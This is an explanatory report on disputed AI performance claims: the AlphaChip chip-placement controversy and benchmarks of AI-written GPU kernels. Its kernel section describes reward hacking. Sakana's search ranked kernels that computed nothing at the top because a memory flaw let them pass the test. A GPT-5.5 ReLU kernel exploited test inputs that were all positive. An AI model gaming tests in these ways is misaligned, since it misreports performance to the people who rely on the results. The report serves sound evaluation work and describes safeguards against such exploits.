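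The comparison with human engineers is clearer. In five of the six BlackParrot and MemPool cases, out of nine cases overall, the engineers beat AlphaChip on all five final metrics (wire length, area, power and both measures of slack). In the sixth, the 45-nanometre MemPool, AlphaChip won only on area, by 0.05%. Results on Ariane were mixed, and AlphaChip's wires were 14% shorter than the engineers' in the 7-nanometre version. The engineers came from IBM Research, ETH Zurich and the San Diego team's own university. They may have been better or worse than Google's engineers, but AlphaChip was not superhuman on these designs.

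The commercial tool produced the shortest wires in eight cases and came within 2% of the shortest in the ninth. Even RePlAce, which *Nature* reported as clearly inferior, produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in six cases, using one processor for less than an hour. This version of RePlAce was newer than the one Google had tested.

Google has said that it uses AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500 macros, so the San Diego team also built a quadruple-sized Ariane with 532 macros. Annealing ran for 10 hours and AlphaChip for 189, and annealing's estimated wire length was 12% shorter. But AlphaChip scaled slightly better. Its wire length was 3.7% more than four times its figure for a single Ariane, compared with 6.4% more for annealing.

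### BlackParrot in detail

The 45-nanometre BlackParrot shows how a layout can win on proxy cost and lose as a chip. Lower is better in every row:

| | AlphaChip | Engineers | Annealing | Commercial tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire-length term | 0.066 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| Density term | 0.755 | 1.158 | 0.711 | 0.882 |
| Congestion term | 1.053 | 1.260 | 0.936 | 1.066 |
| **Proxy cost** | 0.970 | 1.263 | 0.878 | 1.024 |
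| Finished wire length (million µm) | 33.2 | 25.9 | 28.9 | 23.1 |
| Power (mW) | 4,569 | 4,470 | 4,512 | 4,429 |
| Worst negative slack (ps) | 230 | 97 | 230 | 144 |
| Total negative slack (ns) | 1,487 | 322 | 3,013 | 356 |

AlphaChip's proxy cost is 0.066 + 0.5 × 0.755 + 0.5 × 1.053 = 0.970, while the engineers' layout scores 1.263. Density accounts for about 0.20 of the difference and congestion for about 0.10, while the engineers' layout is better by only 0.01 on wire length. In the finished design, however, AlphaChip's wires are 28% longer, its worst negative slack is more than twice as bad, and its total negative slack is more than four times as bad.

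The engineers packed their layout more tightly, which the formula penalises because crowding can make a chip impossible to wire. In this case it did not. Commercial software routed both layouts without breaking any of the manufacturing rules, so AlphaChip's lower density and congestion scores brought no visible benefit. With the *Nature* paper's weights of 0.01 for density and congestion, the engineers would have won by 0.078 to 0.084. (AlphaChip would then have trained towards a different layout, so this doesn't show that it would have lost.)

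Annealing reached the lowest proxy cost in the table, but its total negative slack was twice as bad as AlphaChip's. A lower proxy cost therefore doesn't prove that a chip is better, whether a critic cites it in favor of annealing or a developer cites it in favor of AlphaChip.

### Proxy cost, timing and luck

The San Diego team measured the connection between proxy cost and final quality with Kendall's rank correlation. It compares every pair of layouts and checks whether the one with the lower proxy cost also has the better final metric. The coefficient is +1 if this is always so, 0 if it is so half the time, and −1 if it never is. For 30 layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane, all with a proxy cost below 1.0, the correlations were:

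| Final metric | Correlation with proxy cost |
|---|---|
| Wire length | 0.40 |
| Power | 0.32 |
| Total negative slack | 0.09 |
| Area | 0.06 |
| Worst negative slack | 0.05 |

A correlation of 0.40 means that the layout with the lower proxy cost has the shorter wires in about 70% of pairs. It has the better total negative slack in about 55% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A similar 2023 study of 15 layouts had found a correlation of 0.26 for wire length and 0.20 or less for every other metric.

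Goldie and colleagues point out that most of the 2023 correlations were positive, that weak proxies are common in machine learning, and that the correlations excluded layouts with a proxy cost above 0.9. Excluding bad layouts usually weakens a correlation, and proxy cost may be good at distinguishing terrible layouts from decent ones. But a program near the end of its search has to choose between decent layouts, and proxy cost gives it almost no guidance on their timing.

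Markov uses this to question the *Nature* results. The proxy cost contains no timing term, so AlphaChip's advantage in slack over Google's engineers could be luck. The update shows that slack can vary widely by chance. The team trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane, and total negative slack ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Three of these runs used the same seed and still ranged from 164 to 355. But AlphaChip beat the engineers on worst negative slack in all five *Nature* blocks. If each block were a coin toss, the chance of that would be 1 in 32, so luck alone is a possible explanation but not an especially good one.

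The same noise makes AlphaChip's six timing wins over annealing hard to interpret. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, AlphaChip beat annealing, with 105 nanoseconds to 141. The team ran annealing with nine other seeds. All nine did better than 141 and five did better than 105, so annealing could easily have won this case with another seed.

Wire length is much less noisy. Over repeated runs on the same design, annealing's wires averaged 11% shorter than AlphaChip's. Wire length varied between runs by only 1.5% for AlphaChip and 0.6% for annealing, so the difference is certainly real. But the team made these repeated runs on only one design, and without pre-training, so it is unclear how noisy the other eight cases are.

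### How much computing each method used

For the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, AlphaChip used 8 graphics processors (each worth ten ordinary ones) and 256 collectors for 64.01 hours:

**(8 × 10 + 256) × 64.01 = 21,507 processor-hours**

Annealing used 80 processors for 11.2 hours, or 896 processor-hours. The commercial tool used 8 processors for 20 minutes, or 2.64 processor-hours. AlphaChip needed 24 times as much computing as annealing and about 8,000 times as much as the commercial tool.

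The ratio of AlphaChip's computing use to annealing's depends on how it is calculated. AlphaChip's machines had 576 processor threads, not all of which ran collectors. Counting all of them raises AlphaChip's total to 41,991. Comparing cloud prices avoids having to convert graphics processors. Cheng and colleagues put AlphaChip's machines at $33.06 an hour and annealing's at $3.21, which comes to $2,116 and $36 for this design.

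None of these figures includes pre-training. *Nature* reports 48 hours of it, which on the San Diego team's hardware would be 336 × 48 = 16,128 processor-hours. Google's own pre-training took slightly more, about 19,200. The table spreads the lower figure over different numbers of blocks:

| Way of counting | AlphaChip | Annealing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor-hours, 256 collectors | 21,507 | 896 | 24 |
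| Processor-hours, all 576 threads | 41,991 | 896 | 47 |
| Cloud price | $2,116 | $36 | 59 |
| First row plus pre-training for 1 block | 37,635 | 896 | 42 |
| First row plus pre-training shared by 5 blocks | 24,733 | 896 | 28 |
| First row plus pre-training shared by 20 blocks | 22,314 | 896 | 25 |

Pre-training matters a lot for a company placing one block, but hardly at all for one placing twenty. The 64 hours of fine-tuning matter far more. Google reports fine-tuning each block for up to six hours, or 1,920 processor-hours, only about twice what annealing used here. The San Diego runs took longer partly because the team had fewer collectors and partly because it doubled the iterations to address the complaint about convergence. Stopping early risks understating AlphaChip's quality, while continuing overstates the compute it needs. Testers could avoid both problems by reporting the best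 layout found after 1, 6, 24 and 64 hours.

The comparison with the commercial tool doesn't depend on such choices. Even at 1,920 processor-hours, AlphaChip would need about 700 times as much computing as the commercial tool, for a layout that is worse on every final metric. These figures leave out the commercial tool's licence fee, but AlphaChip users typically need commercial software for the later steps anyway.

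### What remains untested

The largest gap in the independent tests is the lack of Google's own data. The San Diego results show that the released version of AlphaChip loses to strong alternatives on most of these public designs, but not that it loses on TPU blocks, which resemble the blocks it learned from. Both these results and Google's blind study, in which AlphaChip beat two commercial tools on 20 TPU blocks, could be correct. Markov suggests that TPU blocks may be less densely packed than many commercial chips and that their macros may vary less in size. Both differences would suit a method that works on a grid.

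Pre-training on earlier versions of the same block also remains largely untested outside Google. The San Diego team used flipped and shifted copies of a block, which only roughly imitate earlier versions. A chip team would have real ones because it revises each design many times. Markov notes that Google's 2022 follow-up paper found a modest gain in quality from pre-training on earlier versions and none from pre-training on diverse blocks.

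A newer variant of AlphaChip uses DREAMPlace, a modern placement program, instead of the old force-directed method to place the clusters. Goldie and colleagues now recommend it because it gives better results, and the San Diego team predicted in 2023 that a change of this kind would shorten the wires. The main comparison in the update leaves it out because the aim was to test the method published in *Nature*. The team ran the variant on three designs at a reviewer's suggestion, but the reviewers later advised against including the results, and the team published them only in its online repository. The peer-reviewed results therefore test the 2021 method with a newer checkpoint, and may understate what Google can do today.

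Google could settle much of the dispute without revealing its designs. The San Diego annealing program is public, so Google could run it on a few dozen TPU blocks and publish the percentage differences in the post-route metrics.

### Learned placement in 2026

Some researchers still working on reinforcement learning for placement now share the critics' diagnosis of the reward. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue that most such programs fall short of experts because they train mainly on wire length. They tested this by measuring how often a reward based on macro wire length scores an expert's position for a macro above a random sample of alternatives. It did so 54% of the time on Ariane, but only 12% on a larger design, superblue1.

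They learn the reward from finished expert layouts. The program treats each layout as if the expert had placed the macros one at a time, and trains a network to give the expert's choices high scores. A second network then uses those scores to learn how to place macros. After learning from superblue1, the better of two versions produced wires 15% shorter on average than DREAMPlace's on seven designs it had not seen. On superblue1 itself, its wires were 12% longer than the experts' and its total negative slack was 33% worse. Chen and colleagues did not compare it with AlphaChip, annealing or a commercial placer, so the results support the claim that learned placement can beat some earlier methods, but not that it beats the best ones.

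Gao (2026), in *Expertise Can Be Helpful for Reinforcement Learning-Based Macro Placement*, also builds in expert knowledge, and imitates how engineers revise a layout after seeing its final metrics. On average, the method's total negative slack was 33% better than the next best method's in the comparison. Both papers' methods train on something closer to final quality than AlphaChip's proxy cost, which seems like the right direction.

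Classical search has also improved. Markov cites a 2023 macro placement contest in which the top six teams all used traditional optimisation. This is only weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because Google did not enter and the rules penalised programs that ran for more than ten minutes. A 2026 contest allowed an hour per circuit and used the same 17 IBM circuits and the same proxy cost formula as the first San Diego study. In *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, naveenvenkat reports that the winning team's average proxy cost was 0.95, compared with 1.46 for RePlAce in 2023. The team generated many different starting layouts and improved the most promising ones by local search on a graphics processor, without reinforcement learning. But the contest ranked entries by proxy cost alone, so it is unclear whether the winning layouts would make better chips.

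## How the journal, the company and the court handled the dispute

Four institutions have dealt with the AlphaChip dispute: Google, *Nature*, a California court and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. Only Google had the TPU blocks on which the original claim was based. Its staff ran several comparisons and disagreed about the results, most of which remain unpublished. The other three do not appear to have run or commissioned any tests, so their decisions are weak evidence about how good AlphaChip is.

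### Google's internal review

Satrajit Chatterjee managed engineers at Google who evaluated whether AlphaChip could become a commercial product, and he later sued the company. His *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023) gives a detailed account of what happened there and quotes internal emails and reports at length. He swore that the complaint was true, but it presents only his side, and no court is known to have ruled on whether its allegations are correct.

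In the summer of 2020, Chatterjee's team reported that commercial placement tools were competitive with AlphaChip. The team also criticised a comparison on 20 TPU blocks, apparently the blind study that Google's researchers still cite. Chatterjee alleges that AlphaChip's developers customised it for each block, so that its 13 first places came from eight variants, while the two commercial tools ran on default settings. He also alleges that over a third of the runs with Cadence's tool failed, and that the developers counted these as wins for AlphaChip without finding out why.

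If he is right, the blind study is weaker than it looks, because hiding the source of each layout doesn't correct for a tool that crashed. If, for example, the Cadence tool failed on 7 of the 20 blocks and AlphaChip got the win each time, leaving those blocks out would turn a score of 13 to 4 into 6 to 4, which is close to a tie, or a score of 15 to 1 into 8 to 1, which is still a clear win. Goldie and colleagues don't say which score was Cadence's, and they don't address these allegations.

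Google was also negotiating a cloud-computing deal worth about $120 million with a chip-design software company, which the complaint calls "Company S". Sources identified it as Synopsys, according to The Register's *Google's claims of super-human AI chip layout back under the microscope*. Google and Synopsys declined to comment. Chatterjee alleges that AlphaChip's lead authors, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, overstated its performance and withheld information to help secure the deal.

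In one email Chatterjee quotes, Goldie suggested telling Company S that AlphaChip had compared favourably overall but that Google didn't want to focus on making it a product. The company would then "naturally assume that Morpheus doesn't compare *that* favorably", she wrote, using the project's internal name. She may have been avoiding an awkward admission, as Chatterjee believes, or tactfully lowering the company's expectations.

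In October 2020 Chatterjee's team told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division and the paper's most senior author, that simulated annealing seemed to beat reinforcement learning reliably. Dean and his co-authors submitted the paper to *Nature* the following month. Chatterjee alleges that they skipped Google's usual internal review and didn't tell the journal about his team's results. He then wrote a critical memo to senior managers. One accused him of undermining colleagues, while another thought the researchers hadn't cheated but were excited about early results and had perhaps hyped them.

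The managers' discussion ended with a proposal for a "reconciliation" study, which may be the closest anyone has come to a joint test. According to Chatterjee, his team finished it in March 2021 and found that annealing matched reinforcement learning on most blocks, beat it on crowded ones and ran faster. He says that Joe Jiang, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, reproduced the results. If so, people from both teams had agreed on a result unfavourable to reinforcement learning three months before the paper was published. But the findings he quotes compare reinforcement learning only with annealing, so they don't contradict the paper's claim about human engineers.

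Google gave Chatterjee a written warning in April 2021 for making "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". After *Nature* published the paper in June, he and several colleagues wrote the "Stronger Baselines" draft, and in November they asked for permission to publish it. Google appointed a committee, which refused because it thought the experiments didn't support the draft's claims. Goldie and colleagues describe the committee as independent and date the refusal to February 2022. Chatterjee says that its chair reported up to Dean and that he heard of the refusal on 23 March.

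The committee had a legitimate reason to refuse if the draft's reinforcement learning results were wrong. But it could have asked each team to tune its own program on the same blocks and then published the results, whichever side they favoured.

Chatterjee says he responded by threatening to take his concerns to Google's chief executive and board, and that Google fired him for it. His complaint dates the firing to 23 May 2022, which must be a mistake because he had already sued on 6 May. Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) dates the firing to March.

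People at Google dispute his account. Goldie and colleagues point out that a company investigator said under oath that he had admitted having no evidence for his suspicion of fraud. He denies saying this. Goldie has said that he asked to manage the AlphaChip project in 2019, that the team turned him down, and that he later couldn't substantiate his criticisms. She called his conduct a "campaign of misinformation".

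### The lawsuit

Chatterjee sued Google for wrongful termination and whistleblower retaliation. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, calling it "a disagreement between scientists" about how to design chips. On 19 July 2023 Judge Frederick Chung tentatively allowed both claims to proceed, Bloomberg reported, although Google had already won dismissal of other claims. Markov says the case moved ahead in August. There appears to be no public report of a trial, settlement or verdict since then.

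At that stage, a court decides only whether the allegations would support a legal claim if they were true, so the ruling doesn't mean that the judge believed them.

Even a final verdict might be little evidence of how well AlphaChip performs. California law protects employees who report something that they have "reasonable cause to believe" is illegal. Chatterjee could therefore win even if AlphaChip is better than every rival, as long as he had good reason to think otherwise. He could also lose for reasons unrelated to AlphaChip's performance, for example if Google shows that it fired him for something else.

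A trial could still help indirectly by making the internal studies public. The raw results of the blind study and the reconciliation study would be much more informative than the verdict. But according to Communications of the ACM (2023), Google asked the court to seal the amended complaint because it contained confidential material. The company would probably also object to releasing data about its chips.

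### *Nature*'s review and investigation

Andrew Kahng, who later helped lead the San Diego tests, was one of the paper's original peer reviewers. He says in *For the Record* (2023) that he began as Reviewer #3 in November 2020. He also wrote the commentary that *Nature* published with the paper. In it, he said the results could "seem magical" to experienced chip designers and predicted that the industry would try to replicate them.

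*Nature* released the review file in April 2022. In *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) reports that Reviewer #3 had asked for results on the public IBM circuits, and that *Nature* accepted the paper on condition that the authors release their code and data. The paper came out without the IBM results, an important comparison that the editors didn't insist on. Google released code only seven months later, without the TPU blocks.

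By March 2023 *Nature* was looking into the paper again. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University and a former editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, told the magazine that he would not have published it. He objected to the lack of evidence but did not say that the claim was false.

On 20 September 2023 the editors added a note warning that the paper's performance claims were in question and that the editors were investigating. They retracted Kahng's commentary the next day because he had changed his assessment, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). The retraction notice cited new information about the paper's methods. Google told reporters that it had thoroughly vetted the paper and stood by the results.

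The journal began a second round of peer review, which ended in the authors' favour. In April 2024 a senior editor told them that *Nature* would publish an addendum rather than a correction, because "there is little that actually needs correcting". The addendum appeared that September, and the journal removed its warning without a public explanation.

Goldie and colleagues say that *Nature* found Markov's concerns "entirely without merit". The sentence they quote from the editor's message is milder, but it is good evidence that the editors saw no grounds for retraction. It is much weaker evidence that AlphaChip outperforms other methods, because there is no sign that the referees had the TPU blocks or ran any programs on them.

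Markov says the addendum left all the major concerns unresolved. *Updates Spark Uproar* reports that after it appeared, Communications of the ACM asked Google and Google DeepMind for results on public benchmarks, but they didn't provide any. Vardi told the magazine that outsiders could neither verify the claims nor say they were wrong.

### Markov's article and the ACM inquiry

In a November 2024 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Markov accused the *Nature* authors of irreproducible research, cherry-picking and misreporting, and said they had probably let test data leak into training. He also wrote that the internal allegations of fraud "still stand". Goldie and colleagues deny all of this and say he presents no evidence for several of the charges.

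On data leakage, Markov argues that Google hasn't released its training blocks, so nobody outside the company can check whether they resembled the test blocks. That is a good reason to ask for the data, but it isn't evidence of a leak, and Google has never published enough to confirm or rule one out.

Goldie and colleagues also accuse Markov of failing to disclose two conflicts of interest. One is his senior job at Synopsys, which sells tools that compete with AlphaChip. He had disclosed the job in an April 2024 version of the article, which also said that Kahng had supervised his doctorate.

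The other accusation is more serious. Markov's article compares the findings of "three nonoverlapping groups of researchers", one of which wrote the "Stronger Baselines" draft. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov belonged to that group, and that he admitted it on LinkedIn before deleting the post. His article doesn't mention any such role, and it thanks the group for its "hard work and dedication to science".

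If Markov did co-write the draft, its results could still be right. But only one critical study would then come from a group that didn't include him, and that study's senior author was his former doctoral supervisor.

In December 2024 the magazine's editor-in-chief, James Larus, publicly invited Dean and his co-authors to submit their technical response for peer review. There is no public sign that they did. The ACM later added an expression of concern to Markov's article, announcing an investigation into its content and "transparency of disclosure". The notice was still there in 2026, and the ACM doesn't appear to have announced an outcome.

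### Interests on both sides

AlphaChip is a large part of Goldie's and Mirhoseini's professional reputations. They left Google in 2022, were back at Google DeepMind by late 2024, and later founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company that uses AI to design chips. In *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital introduces them as AlphaChip's creators and says AlphaChip cut floorplanning "from months to hours".

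However, the company's chip-design platform now uses a version of a language model that cost $32 million to develop, according to Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*. Ricursive's success or failure therefore won't show whether AlphaChip was better than annealing.

The critics have interests too. Chatterjee is seeking damages, and his case is stronger if his doubts about AlphaChip were reasonable. Markov's employer sells rival software. Kahng co-developed RePlAce, which the *Nature* paper reported beating. But he first praised the paper and then had to reverse himself in public, so it is hard to argue that he opposed it from the start.

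These interests matter most for Google's blind study and the experiments Chatterjee describes, because outsiders can't rerun them and have to rely partly on the people reporting them. The interests matter less for the San Diego tests on public designs.

### What each institution could decide

| Institution | Question before it | Evidence available to it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's committee | Should Google publish the critical draft? | Both teams' results, and the means to run new tests | Refused in early 2022 |
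| *Nature* | Does the paper need a correction or retraction? | The authors' answers and referees' advice | Addendum in September 2024 |
| California court | Did Google illegally retaliate against Chatterjee? | Sworn statements and internal documents | Two claims allowed to proceed in 2023, no later outcome reported |
| ACM | Are the article's content and disclosures acceptable? | The article and its authors' and critics' statements | No outcome reported |

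Apart from Google, none of these institutions is known to have had a direct comparison in which both sides ran their methods on the same chips, so their decisions should change a reader's view of AlphaChip's performance only slightly. The same would be true if they had decided the opposite. For instance, *Nature* could have retracted the paper because the authors withheld data, and AlphaChip might still have been the best method for Google's chips.

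Journals can do more before publication, when authors still need their approval. *Nature* could have required results on the IBM circuits, which its reviewer requested, before accepting the paper. Those circuits were public, so the test would not have exposed any of Google's designs, and other researchers could have started checking the results in 2021.

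## GPU kernels: large speedups that came from faulty measurement

Nobody outside Google can test AlphaChip on the chip blocks behind Google's claims. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI claimed that its AI system had written programs that ran common AI operations 10 to 100 times faster. Sakana published the programs, so outsiders could test them, and one found a serious error within days.

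A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). Kernels take up most of an AI model's computing time, so faster ones are valuable. METR, a research group that tests the abilities of AI systems, roughly estimated in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide.

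### How a kernel gets its score

The AI system starts with a reference program, usually written in PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models. It has to write a kernel that does the same thing faster, often in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its GPUs. A test program then runs both on the same random inputs and checks that the outputs match. It allows a small tolerance, because two correct programs can round numbers differently. Finally, it times both programs and calculates:

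**speedup = reference time ÷ kernel time**

If the reference takes 3 milliseconds and the kernel takes 2, the speedup is 1.5x. A speedup below 1x means the kernel is slower.

The best-known benchmark of this kind is KernelBench (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which was released with 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 larger neural networks. An obvious way to save time on a chain is to fuse its operations. A fused kernel does several steps in one pass, so it doesn't have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back.

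### Sakana's search and its results

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes Sakana's system, which uses language models from several companies. One model first rewrites the PyTorch code as a function that takes all its settings as inputs. Next, a model translates this function into CUDA. If the result doesn't compile or gives wrong answers, the model gets a summary of the errors and tries again. This process produced a working kernel for over 91% of the tasks.

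An evolutionary search then looks for faster versions of the kernel. In each of ten rounds, the models write four new versions after seeing up to five earlier correct ones, sorted from slowest to fastest. They also see measurements of where the kernel spends its running time, and sometimes have to combine ideas from different kernels. The system archives good kernels and uses them as examples for related tasks. The whole process cost about $15 per kernel and took less than two hours.

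Lange and colleagues' project page lists speedups of up to 381x for instance normalisation, which rescales sets of numbers to a common average and spread. It also lists speedups of up to 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. The median speedup over all 250 tasks was 1.34x.

A single false result can greatly raise the average speedup while barely changing the geometric mean or the median. Suppose 99 kernels have a speedup of 1x and one has a false speedup of 381x. The ordinary average is 4.8x, the geometric mean (which multiplies the values and takes the hundredth root) is 1.06x, and the median is 1x. Most kernel papers use the geometric mean or the median, so a few false results can produce spectacular headlines without changing the overall figure much.

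### How the error came to light

A Twitter user called main_horse tested the published kernels and found that some had passed without a proper check of their answers. Sakana attributed this to a "memory exploit" in its test program but gave few details. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, written by the benchmark's developers, describes a flaw consistent with that explanation. The reference program runs first and leaves its answer in the GPU's memory. If the new kernel's output then occupies the same memory, the correct answer is already there, so a kernel that computes nothing passes the check and is extremely fast.

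This is an example of reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the measurement instead of doing the task. It doesn't require intent to cheat. Sakana's system generated about 30,600 kernels and favoured the fastest ones that passed. A kernel that does nothing runs faster than almost any correct one, so even if such kernels are rare, the search will find some and rank them at the top. The largest speedups were therefore the most likely to be false. Optimising a proxy metric in chip placement carries the same risk.

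Sakana had some warning that its measurements could be faulty. Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company had already thrown out early results in which the system reused answers from a previous PyTorch run. METR had also discarded a suspiciously fast result of this kind, and published its findings six days before the date on Sakana's paper.

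The company first revised the paper to say that the exploit had affected "a small percentage of cases". In a later statement, which Halfacree reproduces, it changed this to "a number of cases" and added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, said it had made its test program more robust, and promised a full revision.

### What remeasurement showed

The first corrected version of the paper lowered the best speedup on instance normalisation from 381x to 4.1x. It lowered the best speedup on lower triangular matrices from 147x to 4.5x, a figure reached only in the best of several trials. The median speedup over all tasks was still 1.34x.

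The corrected paper highlighted other speedups of more than 50x, but these were misleading too, for reasons that had nothing to do with memory:

- Multiplying by a diagonal matrix ran 57 times faster than the reference. But this operation only scales each row by one number, and the reference code didn't use that shortcut. The kernel was correct and the speedup was real, but a programmer could have got much of it by rewriting the PyTorch code.
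- A chain of operations that included a softmax ran 84 times faster. A softmax rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1, and in this task the list had only one number. The result was therefore always 1, and the kernel simply filled it in.
- Another chain ran 85 times faster, but its correct answer is zero for every input.

Noticing that an answer never changes is a legitimate optimisation that a good engineer would also make. But it gives very little evidence that the system can speed up a calculation somebody needs.

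Sakana published its full revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in September 2025. The researchers ran an improved system with newer models on the 200 KernelBench tasks that consist of single operations or short chains. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they excluded 88 tasks they considered flawed.

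The lower figure is more credible but depends on what counts as a flaw. METR had removed only 45 of the 250 tasks, mainly because their outputs were nearly constant or very close to zero. KernelBench accepted errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros will pass if all the correct outputs are smaller than that. Sakana excluded 88 tasks, most of them because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, judged the reference code inefficient. The benchmark's developers repaired tasks where they could, and kept some of the odd-looking ones because real programs contain similar code.

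The revision also introduced a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. It has fewer tasks, taken from common AI models, and tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting conditions. It also covers the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to adjust the model. Sakana's system still beat default PyTorch, by up to 2.5x on the forward pass and by less on the backward pass. Sakana's web page for the system now shows the new paper's abstract, but the original project page still gives figures of 381x and 147x.

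The corrections so far, together with a 2026 result discussed below, are:

| Result | Before correction | After correction | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana, instance normalisation | 381x | 4.1x | More robust test program |
| Sakana, lower triangular matrices | 147x | 4.5x | More robust test program |
| Sakana's improved system, average | 3.13x | 1.49x | 88 of 200 tasks left out |
| GPT-5.5, average | 1.43x | 0.88x | Faster baseline and more varied inputs |

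In the same month that Sakana made its inflated claims, METR showed that the original KernelBench results had understated what AI could do. The language models in the original study managed a speedup of only 1.05x, but Ouyang and colleagues had spent less than a dollar per task and given them little help. METR's agents used the same models on the repaired benchmark and achieved an average speedup of 1.81x, which rose to 2.01x when METR added a newer model.

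METR cautioned that its reference programs were plain PyTorch rather than expert-optimised code, and that no human engineers attempted the same tasks. It also found that its agents' kernels were never as sophisticated as the best open-source ones, such as FlashAttention 2, and that the agents couldn't adapt FlashAttention 2 to new requirements. The result is good evidence that the kernels were useful, but not that AI was better than expert engineers.

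### Why each safeguard works

**Fresh inputs.** A kernel can pass a narrow test by relying on a pattern in the inputs. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a kernel by GPT-5.5 for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. All the test inputs were positive, so the kernel returned them unchanged and scored a speedup of 374x. Zhang and colleagues therefore test each kernel on the original inputs, the same inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and the same inputs with their signs reversed, which exposes the ReLU shortcut.

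A kernel can be fast for one input size and slow for others. Sakana found this with its kernels for layer normalisation and for a small neural-network layer, but its kernels for part of an image-recognition network stayed fast at new sizes. Zhang and colleagues keep the sizes fixed because tuning a kernel for a known size is normal engineering. Both approaches are reasonable, since a company that always runs the same model may only care about one size, while a claim about a general-purpose kernel needs tests on many.

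The test program can give the new kernel its own output memory and fill it with wrong values before the kernel runs. If the kernel does nothing, the wrong values stay in the output and it fails the test.

A kernel's timing is correct only if the clock runs until the GPU has finished, because the main program runs on a separate processor and continues as soon as it sends the kernel to the GPU. A GPU can also work through several queues at once, and a timer that covers only one will miss the work in the others. METR threw out 17 solutions that used multiple queues because it couldn't time them reliably.

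Very short tasks are another source of error, because starting a kernel takes a little time however little work it does. On many KernelBench tasks, this start-up time could hide the difference between a fast kernel and a slow one. The developers made these tasks larger. For example, the time for ReLU increased from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

**Tuned baselines.** Default PyTorch code can be much slower than what an ordinary user could get with little effort, because PyTorch includes a compiler that speeds up many programs automatically. Sakana's paper compares its kernels with both default and compiled PyTorch. Its layer normalisation kernel was 7.84 times as fast as the default version but only 0.69 times as fast as the compiled one. On whole neural networks, the median speed was 1.29 times that of default PyTorch and 0.92 times that of compiled PyTorch. On single operations, however, compiled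 PyTorch was often slower than the default.

Another way to check a claimed speedup is to calculate the shortest time the hardware allows. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision in this example, so the job must take at least 0.14 milliseconds. If the default code takes 0.2 milliseconds (an invented figure), a 100x speedup would mean finishing in 0.002 milliseconds, which is impossible. This check doesn't require knowing how the kernel works, and it could have exposed some false speedups before publication.

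These safeguards don't catch everything. Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that new exploits appear after developers fix the known ones, and recommends reading the code of any kernel with a very high score. Developers can also hide some tests from the agent during the search. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) uses this approach to study thousands of attempts by AI agents to optimise kernels and algorithms. If a program improves on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones, the improvement probably isn't real.

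### Kernel writing in 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot in May 2026. They let the PyTorch reference program use TF32, a setting that makes matrix multiplication much faster on recent Nvidia GPUs at slightly lower precision. Turning on TF32 takes one line of code and made the reference program more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the tasks. Azalia Mirhoseini, one of AlphaChip's lead authors, co-wrote both the original KernelBench paper and this stricter test.

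The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged a speedup of 1.43x under the usual rules, but only 0.88x with the faster baseline and the new inputs. The cause of the drop varied by task. On chains of operations, the faster baseline alone cut the average from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the new inputs then cut it only to 0.85x. On single operations, the new inputs cut the average from 1.37x to 1.17x, and the faster baseline brought it down to 0.90x.

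GPT-5.5 averaged 0.88x, but it beat the faster baseline on 52% of the single operations, 65% of the chains and 32% of the larger networks. Its kernels could still save time overall, because an engineer would use them only where they are faster and keep PyTorch everywhere else. METR scored its agents this way, counting a task as 1x if every attempt was slower than the reference, so the gap between its 2.01x and GPT-5.5's 0.88x doesn't show that AI got worse between 2025 and 2026.

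The test also allowed the models only five answers to each task, with no chance to run or revise them, and the team kept the fastest correct one. The models may have avoided TF32 to preserve precision, in which case the stricter baseline partly penalises that choice. The speedups also don't reflect memory use, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch did.

Systems that can test and revise their kernels seem to do better. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes AI agents that use GPU measurements to improve their code. An earlier version produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks, and the newer version's kernels ran on average 1.56 times as fast as a default PyTorch baseline on the 100 single-operation tasks. The baselines and models differ from those in Zhang and colleagues' test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the chance to revise.

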